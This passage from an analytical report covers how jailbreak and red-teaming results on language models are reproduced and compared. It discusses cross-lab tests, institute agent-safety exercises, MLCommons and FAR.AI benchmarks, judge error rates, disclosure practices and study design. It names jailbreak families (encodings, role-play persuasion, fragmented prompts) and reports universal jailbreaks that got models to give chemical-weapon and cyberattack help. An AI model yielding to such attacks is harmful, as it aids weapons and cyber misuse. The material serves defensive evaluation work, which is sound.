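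In one part of the exercise, OpenAI sent Claude the exact messages from conversations its red-teamers had written to exploit weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. Claude did better than o3, but OpenAI acknowledges that this was to be expected, because the Claude models may have other weaknesses that these messages didn't target. The result is good evidence that those attacks don't carry over well to Claude, but it gives little reason to think Claude is harder to attack.

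Anthropic's results differed in part from OpenAI's. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse. The two companies therefore agreed about o3 but not clearly about o4-mini, which had done well in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. These findings are compatible, since a model can resist jailbreaks and still help a user who simply asks for something harmful. VentureBeat's summary, that reasoning models resist jailbreaks and general chat models are easier to misuse, fits o3 and GPT-4.1. It fits o4-mini less well, because o4-mini is a reasoning model but was more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse.

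Government institutes have run several joint tests, mostly to develop shared methods. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls a proof of concept. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists participants from eight countries and the European Union in a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

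A third exercise tested AI agents in several languages. AISI reports that safeguards were slightly stronger in English overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, but that this didn't hold for every model, scenario or category, so the overall finding was not reproducible within some parts of the same test. The highest pass rate for any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversations. AISI cautions that the models, topics and amounts of data differed between the two exercises. The drop suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, but it can't show that a particular model got worse.

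*Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AISI, 2026) describes the most recent exercise, in which the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested whether agents could complete ordinary office and customer-service tasks without leaking sensitive data. Nobody was trying to make the agents fail, so this was not red teaming. But it faced the familiar problem that people and automated judges may disagree, which Singapore AISI (2026) attributes to their different views of the task and its context.

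Separate tests can also conflict because they measure different things. As described earlier, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, while FAR.AI's fixed attacks did not. AISI's result doesn't show that FAR.AI's is irreproducible, since the same 1,500 attacks might well fail again. But it does refute the broader conclusion that nobody could find a universal jailbreak.

### Publishing attacks without helping attackers

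Publishing an attack lets anyone replay it, including people who want to misuse the model. It also lets the developer block the exact wording without fixing the weakness behind it. The replay rate then falls to zero, but a rerun that generates new versions of the attack may produce almost as many successes as before. Beyer and colleagues warn that training on the published test can also make a model look more robust than it is.

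The conflict is sharpest for replays and reruns. A replay needs the exact prompt, and a rerun often needs the software that generates prompts, which may be more useful to an attacker than any single prompt. Independent confirmation needs neither, because the second team can use its own attacks once it knows the claim, the target system and what counts as success.

Testers can protect a test by keeping it private, as Gray Swan does with the benchmarks behind its hazard tracker. Developers then have a harder time training on the questions, but outsiders can't check the questions' quality. Chouldechova and colleagues needed to read the supposedly harmful requests to discover that many were harmless. A private test also becomes less private each time someone sends it to a company's API. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new test sets regularly, perhaps every quarter. That limits the damage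 from leaks, but a model tested in spring and another tested in autumn will have faced different questions unless the testers run both models on both sets.

Trusted third parties, such as government institutes, can see the attacks and repeat them without making them public. This allows all three levels of reproduction, but only if companies grant access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one interviewee says that because companies give this access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side". This gives testers a reason to soften their conclusions, even if their measurements are accurate. Axios also mentions short testing windows, which make it hard to repeat a long campaign.

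A red team could also publish a hash of its attacks and logs on the day it announces a result, and show the files only to an approved reviewer. The reviewer could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had edited the files since. But this wouldn't show that the files were complete or that the judge was right. A team could run five campaigns, hash the files from each and reveal only the most impressive, unless it had to register every campaign before starting. And nobody else could replay the attacks until the team released the files.

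Delayed release gives developers time to fix a weakness before the details become public. By then the attack may no longer work on the current system, in which case outsiders can reproduce the result only if the old version is still available. The attack may still work on other companies' models that have not been fixed. A delay can also become permanent. The Decoder reports that political pressure kept a major study of AI vulnerabilities from being published. Agreeing on a release date before testing begins would make it harder to withhold results indefinitely, though a team might still need to postpone publication if a dangerous attack has no fix.

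## Standards and a design for a fair comparison

Two red teams can compare results most easily if they agree beforehand on what to test and how. Several organisations have published standards that the teams could adopt for this purpose. MLCommons and FAR.AI each specify a test, while the documents from OWASP, NIST, ISO/IEC and the EU mostly cover how an organisation plans, records and acts on its testing.

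### MLCommons and the resilience gap

MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium of companies and academics that builds AI benchmarks. It published version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025, as a draft. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe the procedure. The tester first sends a model 1,200 prompts from 12 categories of harm, without any jailbreak. The tester then rewrites the same prompts with known jailbreak tactics and sends those. One judge model marks every response as violating or non-violating, and the result is

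resilience gap = safe rate without attacks − safe rate under attack.

Across 39 open-weight models, the average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. For five models that also accept images, it fell from 83.25% to 57.98%. These results are weak evidence about today's leading systems because they are more than a year old and MLCommons did not name the models.

Subtracting the baseline makes sense for requests that models answer without any jailbreak, but a gap can also be small because the model did badly before the attack. In the sexual content category, the safe rate fell only from 59.28% to 52.87%. This was the smallest gap of the 12 categories, even though the category had the lowest safe rate under attack.

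A more serious problem is that the judge's error rates must have been different for ordinary responses than for responses to attacked prompts. On a labelled set of attacked prompts, it missed 17.1% of violating responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged about 29.7% of the responses in the baseline test even if all of them had been safe, but it flagged only 20.1%.

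Correcting the result under attack with the published error rates gives a true violation rate of about 19%. If the judge made no mistakes in the baseline test, the true rate there was about 20% and the attacks had no effect on average, but if every baseline flag was a false alarm, the attacks raised the rate by 19 points. The labelled set had only 921 items, so the error rates may not be typical of the 39 models. The attacks probably had some effect, since almost every tactic cut the safe rate of at least one model by more than 30 points, but the size of the average effect is very uncertain.

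Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this judge is not accurate enough for a final benchmark, but expect the grading to compensate. A model gets a "Good" if it has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference model. But this comparison doesn't remove false alarms. If the reference model violates the rules in 1% of responses and another model in 4%, a judge with the published error rates would flag about 30% and 32% respectively, so both models would get the same grade.

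### The taxonomy and version 1.0

The choice of tactics also affects the result. Version 0.5 gives every tactic equal weight, so adding weak ones makes every model look safer. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a taxonomy for choosing tactics more systematically. The taxonomy has four families: small changes to the wording, encodings, open persuasion such as role-play, and prompts assembled from fragments.

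Each attack belongs in exactly one category, according to its main mechanism. This prevents one attack from counting twice, and is the closest any of these standards comes to a rule for merging duplicates. But two people could reasonably disagree about the main mechanism of an encoded request that also claims false authority. The rule also hides when an attack combines mechanisms, as nearly all of FAR.AI's attack variants do.

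MLCommons (2026) stresses that the taxonomy is not a benchmark release. Maple and colleagues held back comparative results because they had not measured the judge's reliability for each family of attack and thought publishing the results could mislead readers. They were right to do so, given the error rates in version 0.5.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) followed in October. One of its aims is to separate a model's robustness from variation between judges. It takes attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and covers each category of the taxonomy without trying to include every variant. It tests only single text messages, not longer conversations, images or agents that use tools. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons had planned this version for the first quarter of 2026, with support for more than text.

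### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards sets a pass-or-fail minimum rather than a graded scale. A model's safeguards should be good enough that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails certainly lacks state-of-the-art security, but one that passes may still be insecure.

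A minimum standard needs less precision than a ranking. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both fail the standard, however we interpret the difference between their counts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that the standard relies only on defences that other developers already use, so a company can't easily object that it is impossible to meet. But the standard can't distinguish between two models that pass.

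FAR.AI also took more care than most with its attacker goals. Half are technical requests, which outside specialists reviewed to check that the information itself is dangerous and the requests have no ordinary use. The other half state their harmful intent more openly. Reviewers agreed less about the chemistry and explosives requests, but without a jailbreak the models refused almost all of them.

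| | MLCommons version 0.5 | FAR.AI Minimal Standard 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goals | 1,200 prompts, 12 categories | 360 goals, five domains |
| Budget | The same set of tactics for every model | 1,500 variants, tested in three stages |
| Attempts | One message for each prompt and tactic | A fixed message, sometimes with a fixed follow-up |
| Judge validation | 921 labelled items | 600 human-labelled responses |
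| Merging of duplicates | None, because it reports rates | None in the headline counts |
| Severity | None | None |
| Records | Versions, system details and hashed logs | Public method, with full details for approved readers |
| Result | A grade relative to a reference model | Pass or fail |

Neither test lets the attacker adapt to the target's responses, and neither rates severity. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal for grading jailbreaks, which Ferreira reported in November 2026, could eventually provide severity scores.

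### Standards for the process

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) is practical, voluntary guidance for red-teaming models, applications and agents. It divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Companies can get certified against it, but it doesn't prescribe a jailbreak test, a number of attempts or a passing score. Goel and colleagues suggest that a company could use it by setting a maximum resilience gap for each kind of harm before releasing a model. Because each company would choose its own maximum, two certified companies could have very different safeguards.

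The standard is more useful for record-keeping. Goel and colleagues list what an auditor should receive, including the benchmark and judge versions, hardware and software details, and a log of every prompt and response with hashes. Another team could use the log to check many of the previous section's explanations for a failed rerun.

The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. It groups risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and leaves the design of individual tests to the organisation using it.

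The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Signing the accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations but doesn't specify the attacker goals, the number of attempts or the judge. Two companies could therefore both comply and still publish results that can't be compared.

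### Reporting jailbreaks to a shared registry

Rich Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside researchers often have no good way to report jailbreaks. In August 2026, they wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete reporting route. Both companies required a non-disclosure agreement for weapons-related jailbreaks, and Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't require one, and researchers can report the same jailbreak to other companies. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model gave instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

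They want developers to make four changes now:

- Limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work after a fix or a set period, and can tell governments and other affected companies.
- Publish the criteria for a high-severity jailbreak, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm.
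- Regularly share jailbreak data and defences with other developers.

In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them on one scale, alert every affected company and coordinate publication. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Software security has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

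A shared registry would make counts more consistent. Suppose three researchers each report the same role-play technique to two companies, and each company logs every report separately. Together, the companies would list six vulnerabilities. A registry with a single rule for merging duplicates would list one technique that affects two models. Its records would also show when different teams had found the same weakness, which capture–recapture estimates require.

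The registry could also store the exact attack and replay it after each update. If an attack fails 30 times in a row, its success rate on replay is probably below 10%, which is better evidence of a fix than the developer's announcement. To report typical repair times fairly, the registry would have to include jailbreaks that remain unfixed, using the survival methods described earlier.

The published counts would still be a poor way to rank models, because a company will receive more reports if it pays well for them or if its model is popular with researchers. The registry would also hold working attacks, which would make it an attractive target for theft.

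### A worked design

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new red-teaming method is better than an old one, and whether the answer is the same for models X and Y. Both methods are automated and adapt to the target's responses. The team will use the 20-attempt rate as its main result.

Before testing, the team publishes its plan, including the success criterion, the exact model versions and the analysis. It draws all the attacker goals from one defined population and removes any that both models answer without a jailbreak. It then runs both methods on the same goals against both models.

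Each method gets 20 attempts per goal and the same spending limit, which covers the attacker model as well as the target. Each also gets the same preparation: 50 practice goals that don't appear in the test, nine settings to try and eight hours of an expert's time. Nobody changes the settings after this preparation. The inventors of the new method have little reason to tune the old one well, so someone else should, ideally the old method's original authors.

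The team runs the four combinations of method and model in random order over the same few days, so that an unannounced update to model X affects both methods about equally. The update could still distort the comparison between X and Y, so the team also checks for model changes before and after the runs.

An automated judge alone is not reliable enough to measure a 20-attempt success rate. If it had the 2.3% false positive rate of FAR.AI's judges and its mistakes were independent, about 37% of the goals that a method never achieved would be counted as achieved. People therefore check every success the judge reports, without knowing which model or method produced it. For each of the four combinations of model and method, they also check a sample of the responses the judge rejected, giving extra weight to borderline ones. Each run uses all 20 attempts even after an apparent success, because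 that success may turn out to be false.

The team has also written a rule in advance for when to count successful attacks as one finding, for example when they use the same main technique in the same harm domain. Two people independently rate the severity of each finding against a dated list of tools that attackers already have. The team publishes how often each finding occurred and how many findings reached each severity level, instead of an average.

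### How many goals the test needs

The team wants to detect a difference between success rates of 10% and 5%. If each method had its own independent set of goals, the number of goals per method would be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the methods are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.10 and *p*₂ = 0.05, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 goals.

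| True success rates | Goals needed per method |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | About 200 |
| 10% and 5% | About 430 |
| 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |
| 10% and 8% | About 3,200 |

A test with 72 goals per method, the number in each of FAR.AI's domains, would detect the difference between 10% and 5% only about a fifth of the time. If the goals come in groups of five similar requests, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the team needs about 600 goals per method instead of 430.

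Judge errors can further increase the number of goals needed. If each method got one attempt per goal and the team relied on judges with FAR.AI's error rates, true rates of 10% and 5% would be measured, on average, as 9.7% and 6.0%. The test would then need about 820 goals per method. Improving the judge can therefore help as much as doubling the number of goals.

Using the same goals for both methods usually reduces the number needed. If both methods succeed on 3% of goals, the new one alone succeeds on 7% and the old one alone succeeds on 2%, the team needs about 280 goals. If their successes are unrelated, it needs about 440. The team can't know beforehand how much the successes will overlap, so 430 is a reasonable choice.

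With 430 goals, two methods, two models and 20 attempts, the test produces 34,400 responses. At two cents each, they would cost about $690. The judge would wrongly flag almost 800 of them, so people might have to read about 1,000 responses, including the real successes. Two readers spending five minutes each on every response would need about 170 hours in total, which makes human checking by far the largest expense.

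### Reading the results

Suppose the test gives these results:

| Goals achieved, out of 430 | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| By both methods | 13 | 17 |
| By the new method only | 30 | 15 |
| By the old method only | 9 | 13 |
| By neither | 378 | 385 |
| Total for the old method | 22 (5.1%) | 30 (7.0%) |
| Total for the new method | 43 (10.0%) | 32 (7.4%) |
| Lead of the new method, with 95% interval | 4.9 points (2.1 to 7.7) | 0.5 points (−1.9 to 2.9) |

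A paired analysis uses the goals on which only one method succeeded. Model X has 39 such goals, and the new method succeeded on 30 of them. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in 1,000. Ignoring the pairing would give a wider interval, from 1.4 to 8.4 points.

On model Y, the new method has no clear advantage. One clear result and one unclear result can come from similar true effects, so this alone does not show that the method works better on X than on Y. The team should compare the two leads directly. They differ by 4.4 points, and if results on the two models are unrelated from goal to goal, the interval runs from 0.7 to 8.1, so the new method probably has a larger advantage on X. In general, detecting a difference between two leads takes about twice as many goals as detecting one lead of the same size.

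Y looks more vulnerable under the old method and X under the new one, but neither difference is large enough to be clear. The team can recommend the new method for testing X, but it has no good basis for ranking the models.

### Training to the test and missing new attacks

Critics of standard tests worry that developers will train their models on the test. This matters less when the test sets a minimum requirement than when it ranks models. If a developer trains a model to resist every attack in the Minimal Standard, those attacks stop working, which is what FAR.AI wants. But the model's score then no longer shows how well it resists other attacks.

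Private tests, such as Gray Swan's, reduce this risk. MLCommons's main safety benchmark has 12,000 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 private ones for official tests. In version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons kept the attacks themselves secret and described them only to the owners of the models it tested.

A tester can also measure the problem by keeping some techniques private. If a model's attack success rate falls from 20% to 2% on published techniques but only to 15% on private ones, most of the improvement is specific to the published techniques. New wordings of published techniques would not reveal this, because the model may have learned to recognise the techniques themselves.

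The stronger objection is that the Minimal Standard misses new attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. That doesn't contradict the standard, which sets only a minimum, but a buyer could easily mistake a pass for evidence that nobody can break the model.

Regular updates reduce this problem. Maple and colleagues, for example, have a rule for quickly adding attacks that spread among practitioners or get substantial press coverage.

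Updates to a fixed test can't cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. A developer should therefore spend part of its budget on open-ended red teaming and report those findings separately from the fixed test's results.

### A reporting checklist

A red team that publishes a comparison should report the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The quantity the test estimates, and the comparison chosen in advance |
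| Target system | Exact version, system prompt, settings, filters, tools and test dates |
| Attacker goals | Source, selection rule, number, and how often models comply without a jailbreak |
| Budget | Attempts per goal, stopping rule, tokens, money and expert hours |
| Tuning | Settings tried for each method, who tuned them, and on which goals |
| Success rates | One-attempt rate and the full curve, with intervals that allow for related goals |
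| Judge | Version, instructions, and error rates for each model and method |
| Findings | Merging rule, and how often each finding occurred |
| Severity | Both raters' scores on each axis, the date, and the tools used as a baseline |
| Replay | Number of replays and replay rate for each published success |
| Logs | Every prompt, response, error and retry, or a hash of the files and who may inspect them |
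| Interests | Who paid for the test, who chose the attacks, and who could block publication |
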